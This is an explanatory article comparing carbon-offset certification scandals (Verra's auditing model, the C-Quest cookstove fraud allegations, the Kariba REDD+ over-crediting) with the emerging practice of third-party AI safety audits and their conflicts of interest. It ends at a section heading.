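# What Carbon Offset Scandals Teach About Third-Party AI Safety Certification

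## How carbon credits are certified and what an AI audit checks

A carbon credit, also called a carbon offset, is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that emits a tonne can buy a credit and count the project's tonne against its own. Some governments let companies use credits to meet legal emission limits. In the voluntary market, companies buy credits by choice, for instance to meet their own climate targets.

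The buyer of a carbon credit cannot see the tonne of carbon dioxide it represents and has to trust the organisations that certify it. Customers and governments similarly cannot look inside an AI company to find out whether its safety claims are true, so they want an outside party to check. The carbon credit system has been running for two decades, and Giles and Coglianese argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that its auditors have approved many projects that overstated their carbon savings. AI auditing is only starting, and six AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

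### One credit, from rulebook to retirement

Verra, a non-profit in Washington, DC, is the largest registry in the voluntary market. A registry sets the crediting rules, approves the auditors and issues the credits. Verra accounted for 64% of the credits that buyers used in 2024, according to *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a paper for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S.

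Certification starts with a methodology, the registry's rulebook for calculating how many credits a type of project earns. A forest project and a cookstove project follow different methodologies, and sometimes several exist for the same type of project. Ostfeld cites a study of forest methodologies in which one project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one methodology as under another. Project developers, the organisations that run the projects and sell the credits, have drafted methodologies and submitted them for approval, though Verra (2026) has since moved to a process that it mostly leads.

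After choosing a methodology, the developer writes a project description and lists the project publicly. It also hires an auditor, formally called a "validation and verification body", from the firms Verra has approved. Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025) requires the developer to show proof of this contract before validation can begin. Verra keeps the contract private. The public then has 30 days to comment on the project.

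The auditor has two jobs, validation and verification. In validation, the auditor decides whether the project plan follows the rules and whether the assumptions behind its forecast are reasonable. The developer then runs the project, collects data and writes a monitoring report. In verification, the auditor checks whether the tonnes reported for that period are materially correct. For this check, Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025) allows errors, omissions and misrepresentations to total at most 1% of the claimed tonnes for large projects and 5% for all others. The same firm may carry out the validation and the first verification, but a different firm must do the next one, and no firm may verify more than six years in a row.

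Verra's staff review the auditor's work and can send back up to three rounds of questions. Once they approve the request, Verra collects a levy, generates serial numbers and deposits the credits in the developer's account. The developer sells them directly or through intermediaries. A buyer that wants to count a credit against its own emissions retires it, which takes it out of circulation.

Most of the money in this chain comes from the developer. The amounts below are from Verra's fee schedule of July 2026.

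| Step | Who pays | Who receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Developer | Verra | $1,500 |
| Validation | Developer | Auditor | Set by contract |
| Registration review | Developer | Verra | $3,750 |
| Verification | Developer | Auditor | Set by contract |
| Review of the verification | Developer | Verra | $5,000, half of it an advance on the levy |
| Issuance levy | Developer | Verra | $0.23 per tonne claimed, leaving out buffer credits |
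| Sale | Buyer | Developer or intermediary | Market price |
| Transfer or retirement | Account holder | Verra | $0.02 per credit |
| Annual fee for auditors | Auditor | Verra | $5,000 for one programme |

Issuance fees brought Verra about $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue, and Ostfeld concludes that the registry has a financial reason to approve more credits. The current fee schedule weakens this point somewhat, because Verra now bases the issuance fee on the tonnes the developer claimed. If its reviewers cut a claim from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000, the fee stays at $23,000 and the developer pays twice as much per credit. Verra therefore loses no issuance fees by being strict with a claim, as long as the developer takes all the remaining credits. It still earns more when developers claim more.

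The auditor's position is more awkward because it relies on the companies whose claims it checks for future work. Verra defended the arrangement to the climate news outlet Drilled by pointing out that the party seeking certification also pays the auditor in finance and food safety. Another registry, Isometric, selects and pays the auditors itself and charges its fees to credit buyers. This removes the developer's leverage over the auditor, although buyers can also gain from a generous count of credits.

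### How the number of credits comes about

In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

**credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage**

The baseline is an estimate of the emissions that would have occurred without the project. The developer can measure the project's actual emissions or estimate them from data, but nobody can measure the baseline, because the project went ahead.

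Leakage is harm that moves outside what the developer measures. If a project stops logging in one forest, the loggers may move to the next valley, or higher timber prices may lead other firms to cut more elsewhere. For projects that change how a forest is logged, Verra allows the developer to deduct a fixed share for the price effect, between 0% and 70% depending on how much logging the project prevents and where it is likely to move. Developers do not have to count leakage into other countries.

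Two further conditions have no term in the formula. The first, additionality, is that the benefit would not have occurred without the money from credits. A wind farm that investors would have built anyway is not additional, however much coal power it displaces. Verra requires the developer to show that no law already demands the activity. Outside high-income countries, a law counts only if the state systematically enforces it. The developer must then pass whatever test the methodology contains. If the project would have gone ahead regardless, the true baseline is the project's own emissions, so the benefit is zero.

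Permanence is the condition that the benefit lasts as long as the certificate claims. It matters most for forests and soils, where a fire can release in a week carbon that took decades to store. For projects with this risk, Verra requires at least 40 years of monitoring. It also holds back some of each project's credits from sale and puts them in a shared reserve called a buffer pool. When a project loses stored carbon, Verra cancels credits from the pool to cover the loss, and buyers keep the credits they bought from that project. Projects that cut methane from landfills don't contribute to the pool because they store no carbon.

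**Example.** An invented forest project has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. Measured project emissions are 60,000 tonnes and leakage is 5,000 tonnes.

100,000 − 60,000 − 5,000 = 35,000 credits

The project has a risk rating of 20%, so 7,000 credits go into the buffer pool and the developer sells 28,000. (In practice Verra applies the rating only to the change in stored carbon, which can be smaller than the total. The example ignores the difference.)

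Now suppose that the baseline was wrong, and that without the project emissions would have been 70,000 tonnes.

70,000 − 60,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 tonnes

The project received 35,000 credits for a benefit of 5,000 tonnes. Verra credited it seven times over, although every measurement was right.

The baseline in this example is only 43% too high, but the percentage error in the credits is much larger. The credits are a small difference between large numbers, and the full 30,000-tonne overestimate carries over into them. With a true baseline of 65,000 tonnes, there would have been no benefit. An ordinary measurement error has a much smaller effect. If the developer had understated project emissions by 2%, or 1,200 tonnes, the claim would have been off by about 3%, which is within the 5% threshold.

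The buffer pool does not protect the buyer here either, because its 7,000 credits come from the same inflated calculation and have only 1,000 real tonnes behind them. The developer has 28,000 credits to sell instead of the 4,000 an accurate baseline would have left, and Verra's levy is $6,440 instead of $920.

Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told Drilled that an auditor only has to check whether a project meets the registry's requirements, not give an independent view on whether its claims make sense. This slightly overstates the rules, since Verra asks the auditor to assess at validation whether the assumptions are reasonable. But the stated objective of both validation and verification is conformance with the registry's rules and the methodology, so a developer who follows a weak methodology exactly still conforms.

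### What an outside party checks at an AI company

The vocabulary is less settled in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is an evaluation. The test becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares the result with a criterion or a claim and draws a conclusion for others to rely on.

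A certificate is the statement issued at the end of an assessment, which outsiders use without seeing the evidence. In the carbon market, the credit itself serves as the certificate. Some certificates exist in AI, such as Anthropic's for ISO 27001, an information security standard, but a safety assessment more often ends in a report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's board the full report and the public a shortened or redacted version.

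What the outside party certifies also varies. Four kinds of claim come up repeatedly, and different people depend on each.

**Compliance with a safety framework.** A safety framework is a company's own policy for keeping the most serious risks of its models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer can check the company directly against the framework's text, or first turn the text into a list of controls and look for each one. Boards, senior managers, customers and governments rely on the result, as do employees who can't see the safety work. Competitors also rely on it, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already deployed.

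Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, just as a carbon project can comply perfectly with a weak methodology. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because the company writes its own framework and no registry has to approve it.

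**A model's test results.** Evaluators test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Developers use such results when deciding whether to release a model. Customers, insurers and governments mostly see them second-hand, in the documents that companies publish alongside the model.

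The meaning of the score is less certain than the score itself. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and to predict how people will use or misuse a system. The closest parallel in AI to the permanence problem in carbon credits is that audit results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want audit findings to expire automatically once the underlying assumptions no longer hold.

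A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include test results and compliance findings. The company's leadership, or a regulator with the power to stop the system, relies on the safety case to decide whether the system goes into use. The argument may rest on added risk, which is how much more harm someone could do with the model than with search engines, textbooks and the models already available. That comparison is a baseline in the same sense as in the carbon market, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is fair.

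Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Laws often define frontier models by this number, so regulators rely on it to decide which companies have which duties. Brundage and colleagues give it as their example of a specific claim that an auditor can confirm as true or false. It is harder for the auditor to be sure that the company has disclosed all of its training runs. Even a correct figure is only a rough guide to danger. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by what models can do, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk.

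As in the carbon market, the company under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer. AI developers grant access to confidential information mostly through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. They can also influence the timing and scope of the review and what the reviewer publishes. Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for other ways to pay reviewers. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

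Outsiders can check carbon credits more easily than AI audits. Verra does not allow developers to treat the baseline, the additionality argument or the credit calculation as commercially sensitive, so a researcher can obtain the documents and repeat the calculation. Much of the evidence in an AI audit is confidential for good reasons, including security, so few people outside the company will ever be able to repeat the work.

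Even with access to documents, auditors must make judgements. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the environmental news site Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements by the auditors in a single carbon audit. Pollution allowances are easier to verify, because instruments can monitor emissions from a chimney in real time. Among the AI claims, a compute figure is closest to this kind of measurement. A safety case built on added risk is much closer to a forest credit, which depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Buyers of credits and readers of AI audits both need to know whether a certificate depends on a measurement or on a judgement of this kind.

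## The 95 disputed Verra projects and their auditors

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office under President Obama, examined who had audited some of the worst carbon projects. Verra could expel one or two careless firms if they had approved all the projects, but if many firms had approved them, the fault more likely lay in a system that lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Coglianese and Giles published their results in 2025 in a long report, *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*, and in the shorter article in *Science*.

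The 95 projects were all registered with Verra and had claimed far too many credits. Each was included because Verra had later rejected or suspended it, or because peer-reviewed research had found that it significantly exaggerated its credits, according to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The projects protect forests, distribute efficient cookstoves or change how farmers water rice fields, which can reduce methane.

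The 95 projects had gone through 305 audits. Of Verra's 33 approved auditors, 21 had worked on at least one of the projects, Coglianese and Giles write in a reply to their critics, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. Those 21 were 64% of the auditors still active in December 2024, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

### What the count can show

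The list includes 21 firms, or 64% of all Verra's active auditors, so one or two bad auditors cannot explain the failures. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) at first mistakenly described the 64% as the share of these projects' auditors who had missed the flaws, and the site later corrected the article.

A firm also counts among the 21 if it did just one of the 305 audits. There were about nine audits for every firm on Verra's list, so a large and mostly careful firm could easily be included. Verra looked at the same projects and found that four auditors had done most of the validations in which problems came to light. Both counts can be right, because Coglianese and Giles included any audit of a project and Verra counted only validations. Verra's figure doesn't prove much about the four firms either, unless we know what share of all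 validations they do. The industry is small. In the Clean Development Mechanism, an older crediting scheme run by the United Nations, ten auditors did about 99% of the verifications in one recent reporting period, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for credits. The report collects the views of a working group on auditors that included Verra and the auditors' trade body.

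The bigger limitation is that the sample has no comparison group of sound projects. An auditor approved every registered project, good or bad. The sample also omits projects that auditors rejected, so nobody can calculate how often auditors stop a bad project. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Coglianese nevertheless applied the legal maxim "the thing speaks for itself" to the auditors' record.

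A better test would match each of the 95 with a sound project of the same type and age. Researchers could then check whether the auditors of the 95 relied more on repeat business from the developer. Coglianese and Giles did not attempt this and state that their sample is not meant to be representative. Their evidence that client payment distorts audits comes from earlier research on auditors in other fields, and the 95 projects are consistent with that research but are not a test of it.

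The data for a better test is hard to get because a refusal may leave little record. ICVCM's working group wants registries to prevent "opinion shopping", its term for developers changing auditors while findings are unresolved. It also recommends a central database of rejections, cancellations and negative opinions, which would supply much of the data the study lacks.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

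Coglianese and Giles often cite research in which 80% or more of credits do not reflect real emission reductions. The figure most likely comes from a 2024 *Nature Communications* article by Benedict Probst and colleagues. According to Mongabay, they reviewed 2,346 projects worldwide, which had received credits for nearly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and estimated that more than 84% of those credits did not represent real reductions.

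These projects account for about a fifth of all credits ever issued. If every credit outside the review were sound, about 17% of all credits would be bad. The true share is probably much higher, but we cannot determine it from a review that did not cover the other projects. A buyer can also learn little about a particular credit from an average. Probst wants to start by excluding the types of project that clearly do not work, which implies that some types are better than others.

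The campaign group Corporate Accountability examined 43 of the largest projects of 2024 and judged 47.7 million of their credits unlikely to deliver the promised reductions. That was roughly 23% of all credits that buyers in the voluntary market retired that year. This doesn't contradict the earlier percentage, because the 23% is a share of the whole market, not of the credits from those 43 projects.

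The 84% also cannot be used as an error rate for auditors, because an auditor can correctly follow a flawed methodology. Probst told Mongabay that even with better audits "you still often have flawed methodologies".

### Why an honest auditor may favour the client

Coglianese and Giles propose two mechanisms, neither of which requires bad faith. One is the fear of losing clients. Auditors compete for contracts and know, without being told, that a developer is unlikely to rehire a firm that refused a large share of its credits. If the 80% figure is roughly right, a strict auditor would have to refuse about four out of five credits across much of its business, and Giles doubts that any firm could survive that.

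The other mechanism is self-serving bias, an unconscious tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favour or a client's. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy about laboratory experiments in which researchers had auditors imagine that they represented the seller in a made-up transaction. The auditors had nothing to gain, yet they supported the seller's view more than people who did not represent the seller. In another experiment, researchers tried to make financial auditors more careful by having them explain their reasoning to a small panel, but the bias got worse. If that result carries over to carbon credits, Verra's rounds of questions may sometimes make auditors hold more firmly to their conclusions, although Verra's staff can still refuse the credits.

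Changing how auditors are chosen and paid may address only one of these two problems. An auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid would have less reason to worry about repeat business, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, found less false reporting when pollution auditors worked under such rules. But unconscious bias might shift to favor whoever the auditor now regards as the client.

Both mechanisms can affect a judgement more than a meter reading. If an auditor misreads a gas meter at a landfill, a second auditor can check the meter and find the mistake. But Coglianese and Giles wrote in *Science* that "no quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent". For a forest project, the auditor has to decide whether the owner would have cut down the trees without the money from credits. Several answers may be defensible, and the developer naturally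 proposes one that earns a lot of credits. If the auditor accepts it, nobody can prove that the auditor made an error.

Small concessions also compound. Suppose that 20 of the more than 100 judgements Giles counted in one audit each raise the number of credits by a hypothetical 5%, and that the effects multiply. The project then receives 2.65 times as many credits as it should (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65), although no single judgement looks dishonest. Verra's limits on errors would not help if the auditor had accepted every assumption as reasonable.

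### The registry's own interest

Verra earns fees when it issues credits, which gives it a reason to want more of them. Ostfeld argues that competition makes this worse, because developers can choose among registries and methodologies and tend to prefer those that yield more credits for the cost. A registry with a reputation for strictness could lose projects to its rivals.

Verra's board and advisory committees also include developers and buyers of credits, who have a stake in the market. In 2024 a representative of Volkswagen ClimatePartner sat on the advisory group for Verra's main crediting programme. Volkswagen is the seventh-largest buyer of credits of all time, according to figures that Ostfeld cites. Giles points out that buyers also want more credits for their money, so they may not push for strictness.

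Registries have a reason to be strict, since the market depends on trust. After a series of scandals, the market shrank from about $2 billion a year at its peak to around $500 million in 2024. But a registry collects its fees when it issues credits, while the loss of trust may come years later and hurt its competitors too.

Giles predicts that registries will take only superficial action against auditors. Verra has gone somewhat further, rejecting 37 rice projects in China and suspending four auditing firms that worked on them. But Verra described these as its first significant sanctions on developers and auditors, and its main programme dates from 2005.

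### Verra's reply

Verra's main defence is that safeguards matter more than who pays the auditors. Accreditation bodies check that auditors are competent and impartial, and Verra's own reviewers frequently find problems in audits before it issues credits. Since 2024 Verra has also scored auditors and threatened to suspend those who do not improve. It repeats its comparison with finance and food safety, asks who else would pay, and argues that projects differ too much for anyone to fix a standard price in advance. Coglianese and Giles summarise this defence as "everyone does it", which undersells it by leaving out the safeguards.

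Verra also objects that the 95 projects failed for different reasons. It blames the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by the developer. It accepts that auditors performed badly in the rice cases and says it punished them. It attributes the forest cases largely to old methodologies it has since replaced. It also rejects a study by West and colleagues, one of those behind the forest cases. No project had completed registration under the new forest methodology when Verra replied, so nobody could yet judge how auditors would apply it. Verra notes that the 95 make up less than 4% of its registered projects.

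The comparison with other industries is the weakest part of this reply. Clients commonly pay their auditors, but much of the research on self-serving bias comes from financial auditing, one of Verra's own examples. Financial auditors can also check most transactions against invoices and bank records, while no equivalent records exist for a baseline. ICVCM's working group reported that major audit firms are cautious about giving carbon credits "reasonable assurance", the high level of confidence usual in financial reporting. The firms cite a lack of consistent accounting and assurance frameworks for credits.

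Verra's claim that safeguards matter more than who pays is better supported. The working group also concluded that changing the payer does not by itself remove conflicts of interest. It considered payment by either registries or developers potentially viable if registries design the arrangement carefully.

The same group wants registries to restrict or ban firms from consulting for clients they also audit, including through affiliated companies. It says auditors should receive a significant part of their fee before the outcome is known, and individual auditors should rotate as well as firms. It also wants guidance on how many days an audit should take, to stop developers from underpaying for rushed work. These proposals apply to all registries, and Verra may already meet some of them, but people inside the industry evidently did not think in July 2026 that the existing safeguards were enough.

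The 4% figure is a minimum, because it divides the number of known bad projects by the number of all registered projects, including those that no independent researcher has examined. The 95 projects also cannot be used to estimate the share of bad projects in the whole market, because Coglianese and Giles chose them for being bad.

Verra's best point is that the count mixes different causes. Coglianese and Giles reply that the cause doesn't matter, because the projects did not deserve the credits and auditors approved them anyway. That refutes the claim, which they attribute to Verra itself, that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real and permanent", but it does not show that the auditors made these mistakes because the developers were paying them.

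### The auditors' reply

REDD-Monitor quotes the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), the auditors' trade body, as saying that auditors assess whether a project conforms to the methodology and the registry's rules, and that issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry.

A good argument for this division of labour is that if auditors could refuse credits whenever they disliked a methodology, two identical projects could get different results depending on which auditor the developer hired. ICVCM's working group describes the auditor's role in much the same way. It also warns that an auditor's potential liability for a large project may be out of proportion to the fee.

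This defence works when the rules are weak, but not when auditors fail to apply the rules they have. Verra requires developers to make conservative estimates where they are uncertain. Ostfeld quotes Haya and colleagues' study of four Verra forest methodologies, which found that developers often used the flexibility in the rules to claim high numbers of credits instead. Even an auditor who checked only for conformity should have objected to that. Haya and colleagues concluded that the worst over-crediting came from poor implementation by developers and "poor verification by auditors in practice", not from the written requirements.

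Their finding also weakens Verra's claim that the research on forest projects does not blame the auditors. Verra's own reply quotes a review that found little evidence that auditors became more diligent after the forest rules became stricter between 2011 and 2019.

If the IAVVB is right about the auditor's job, a buyer's assurance depends mainly on the registry, which earns more when developers claim more. Yet for years buyers have heard auditors called the "backbone" and "cornerstone" of credit integrity, in statements collected by Coglianese and Giles. The limits of the auditor's job are unclear even within the industry. Giles told the Kleinman Center that Verra has recently criticised auditors for missing problems outside the methodology, and the ICVCM working group has asked for a common definition of what auditors are responsible for.

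### The C-Quest case

Some of the 95 projects belonged to C-Quest Capital, which installed efficient cookstoves in places including rural Africa and Southeast Asia. The number of credits depended on how much fuel each stove saved and how many stoves were in use, and the company collected both figures through surveys.

In August 2021, surveys from two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia showed only about half the emission reductions C-Quest had expected. The chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, wrote, "This is a disaster for us", according to the indictment as described in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Prosecutors allege that Newcombe and two colleagues, Tridip Goswami and Jason Steele, agreed to change the results and had someone outside the company fill in false survey forms to match. They also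 allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working.

Newcombe was on Verra's board from 2007 to 2023, including the years of the alleged fraud. Ostfeld reports that C-Quest had also played a central role in developing the cookstove methodology it used. The company itself disclosed the alleged misconduct in June 2024. Verra then reviewed 22 of the company's 26 cookstove projects, found that they had received 5,004,915 excess credits, and cancelled that number at C-Quest's request.

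Prosecutors unsealed the charges against Newcombe and Goswami in October 2024. Steele pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors, who declined to charge the company because it had reported itself. The company settled separately with the Securities and Exchange Commission without a penalty. Newcombe denies the charges, according to Bracewell's *CFTC, DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025).

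In December 2024 the judge postponed the trial because Newcombe was having cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). The latest reports on the case date from August 2025. By then the judge had declined a government request to speed it up (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025), and the next conference was due in 2026 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025). Neither Newcombe nor Goswami had stood trial, so the allegations against them remained unproven.

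If the allegations are true, the problem was false data rather than biased judgement. An unbiased auditor given the false survey forms would have calculated the same inflated number of credits. Having someone else pay the auditor would have helped only if it had led the auditor to distrust the forms and collect some data independently, for example by visiting randomly chosen households unannounced. Checking the developer's own sample might not have been enough, because the stoves in it could already have been repaired. Outside researchers can challenge an inflated forest baseline because its assumptions are published, but a cookstove project's published documents would not reveal that someone had made up the survey answers.

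## The Kariba forest project and inflated baselines

Prosecutors in the C-Quest case allege that people made up survey answers. At the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, Verra found 15 million excess credits, which it attributed to the developer predicting much more deforestation than took place.

### A forecast from 2011

The Kariba project covers 784,987 hectares of woodland in northwestern Zimbabwe, partly along the southern shore of Lake Kariba, according to IGES, a Japanese research institute. It is a REDD+ project, the market's name for projects that earn credits by reducing deforestation and forest degradation. Carbon Green Investments (CGI), a developer based in Guernsey, launched it in 2011 with money and technical help from South Pole, a carbon-credit company that later brought the credits to market.

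CGI used a Verra methodology called VM0009, which Verra has since retired. The developer chooses a reference area similar to the project area, predicts deforestation there, and uses the prediction to estimate how much forest the project saves. CGI expected small farmers, firewood collectors and settlers to clear the land. That was a plausible fear in 2011. According to illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, which defends the project, northern Zimbabwe was suffering from hyperinflation, droughts and land disputes, and its forests were disappearing fast.

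The methodology required developers to compare the forecast regularly with actual deforestation in the reference area. If a project had received too many credits, it had to make up the difference in later periods. Until such a correction, the forecast determined how many tonnes the project could claim. By October 2023, auditors had verified almost 42 million tonnes, and Verra had issued 26.8 million credits for sale.

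### Who replaces the excess credits

According to Sylvera's *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025), the ratings firm concluded in 2021 that the project overstated future deforestation by 75–90%. Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after *The New Yorker* published serious allegations about it. South Pole ended its relationship with the project on 27 October, according to another ratings firm, BeZero Carbon. In 2024 CGI withdrew the project from Verra's registry while Verra was still reviewing it.

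At the end of September 2025, Verra announced that its accounting review had found actual deforestation in the reference area to be "significantly lower" than forecast, but it gave no figure in hectares. It judged that 15,220,520 of the credits it had issued to the project, or 57%, were excess.

| Kariba tonnes | Number | What Verra decided |
|---|---|---|
| Excess credits that buyers had retired | 10,321,531 | Credits stay valid; Verra asks CGI to buy and cancel replacements |
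| Excess credits still in accounts | 4,898,989 | Verra invites the holders to cancel them and asks CGI to cover the rest |
| Other issued credits | 11,602,433 | No action announced |
| Verified but never issued | 10,083,263 | Verra removes them permanently |
| Credits in the buffer pool | 5,049,473 | Verra cancels them |

Verra could normally have deducted the excess from the project's future credits, but CGI had left, so there were no future credits and no account to sanction. In *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) estimated that replacing the 10.3 million retired credits would cost about $37 million even at the lowest market prices. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets. They also pointed out that the exit rule rewards over-crediting, since a developer that has sold too many credits can leave instead of repaying them.

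CGI disputes the demand. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* reports that CGI replied in a letter of 25 September 2025 that Verra, not the developer, had issued the credits, and that five audits had preceded their issue. South Pole says it applied the methodology correctly and that CGI's withdrawal prevented the later correction. South Pole asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million Kariba credits it held. If all of these were excess credits, about 12.7 million remain for CGI or other holders to cover.

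When Verra released the last part of its review in mid-2026, it did not mention any repayment. The retired credits therefore still count as valid, although they are not known to have been replaced. Companies had used Kariba credits to support carbon-neutral claims for cars, coffee, heating oil and private-jet flights, according to Trellis' *Volkswagen and TotalEnergies face risks over ‘limbo’ carbon credits* (2025).

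That last part of the review covered trophy hunting, the sharing of income with local communities, and the project's finances. Verra asked the project's original auditors to reassess their own work, and they found no evidence that the project had broken the rules. This is weak reassurance because the auditors had a reason to stand by their earlier approval and, since CGI had withdrawn, could consult only the evidence from their original audits. Badgley and colleagues note that CGI's founder, Steve Wentzel, had told *The New Yorker* that he kept no records of how he used Kariba funds.

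### How permitted choices raise a baseline

South Pole may be right that it followed the methodology, because the rules left developers a lot of room. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examines the four Verra methodologies behind most REDD+ baselines, including VM0009. The developer makes three main choices.

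The first is the reference area. VM0009 requires it to be similar to the project area in causes of deforestation, terrain, land ownership and distance to markets, but sets no numerical limit on how much they may differ. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, number 934 in Verra's registry, used a reference area about 650 kilometres away that appears to have more people and better access to large markets than the project site. People tend to clear more forest in such places, so the choice raises the baseline even if the developer describes both areas accurately.

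The developer has less freedom over the historical period, which is usually the ten years before the project starts. But many projects claim to have started well before Verra certified them, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023). An earlier start date moves the ten-year window back. If the window covers a land rush or an economic crisis, the forecast assumes that those conditions will continue. The baseline then typically stays fixed for the next ten years.

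The third choice is the model that turns the past into a forecast. A developer may be able to use either the historical average or a rising trend. VM0009 prescribes a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

**share of forest lost = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))**

μ is a function of time, fitted to the reference area's history. On the lower half of the S-shaped curve, annual losses keep growing, so a modest past increase can produce a steep forecast. The curve can also produce an artificial jump in the year the project starts. When the trend is upward, VM0009 does not require developers to use the cautious end of the forecast's margin of error, as another methodology, VM0006, does. Two other methodologies require developers to predict which patches of forest people will clear and to count only those inside the project. These predictions can vary widely depending on the mapping software.

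A hypothetical project protects 100,000 hectares of forest and loses 300 hectares a year. The rules allow every choice in the table below, and each row keeps the choices from the rows above it.

| Choice | Baseline loss per year | Loss the project claims to have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Remote reference area, earlier period, average | 400 ha | 100 ha |
| Reference area nearer a town | 600 ha | 300 ha |
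| Period that includes a crisis | 900 ha | 600 ha |
| Rising trend instead of an average | 1,350 ha | 1,050 ha |

Each choice raises the baseline by 50%. Together they increase the claimed benefit more than tenfold, although the forest and the measurements are the same in every row.

West and colleagues tried this on four real projects, calculating seven baselines for each from the options in the four methodologies. For a Brazilian project, the baselines ranged from 363 to 8,713 hectares of deforestation by 2018, and the developer's official baseline was 4,547. For one in Peru, they ranged from 3,092 to 77,943 hectares, and the official baseline was 26,528. The factor of 14 that Ostfeld cites comes from this study and is the average ratio between the highest and lowest baselines. For two of the projects, the ratio was about 25.

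Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the developer's own. This suggests that the official baselines were seldom cautious. It doesn't prove that the developers deliberately chose high numbers, because different deforestation data explain part of the gap.

### Comparing projects with similar land

To find out whether Kariba was typical, researchers need a better estimate of what would have happened without the projects. Thales West, an environmental scientist in Amsterdam, and co-authors have used synthetic controls for this. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of places without a project, chosen to resemble the project site before the project began. If deforestation later falls at the site but not in the mix, the project probably caused the difference. Unlike a forecast, this comparison accounts for changes such as a new government or a fall in crop prices, as long as they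 affect both the site and the mix.

Their first study, in 2020, covered 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. By Verra's count, it found less deforestation than in the controls at four of them. The 2023 study, which did not include Kariba, covered projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia.

For each site, West and colleagues placed 1,000 circles of the same size at random across the country. They kept those with about as much deforestation as the 10 kilometres around the project, then weighted a few to match the site's features and past deforestation. To check the method, they built a control from the first half of the pre-project years and tested it on the second half. They also ran the comparison on places without a project to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

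The researchers started with 27 projects at 31 sites and dropped five sites that their synthetic controls matched poorly. Six of the remaining 26 sites had significantly less deforestation than their controls. In the version that *Science* published later that year, the number was eight. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had forecast 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported 5.5 million of them, or about 6%.

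That percentage is less exact than it looks, because the calculation gave no credit to projects without a statistically significant reduction, which accounted for 71% of the forecast credits. With so few sites, some real reductions may have been too small to tell apart from chance. Regional averages avoid this problem because they include every site. They suggest that the African projects each saved 412 hectares a year, against predicted losses of 2,700. The figures were 686 and 3,661 in Peru, and 49 and 2,550 in Colombia. The African and Colombian savings could still be due to chance.

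### The dispute over the controls

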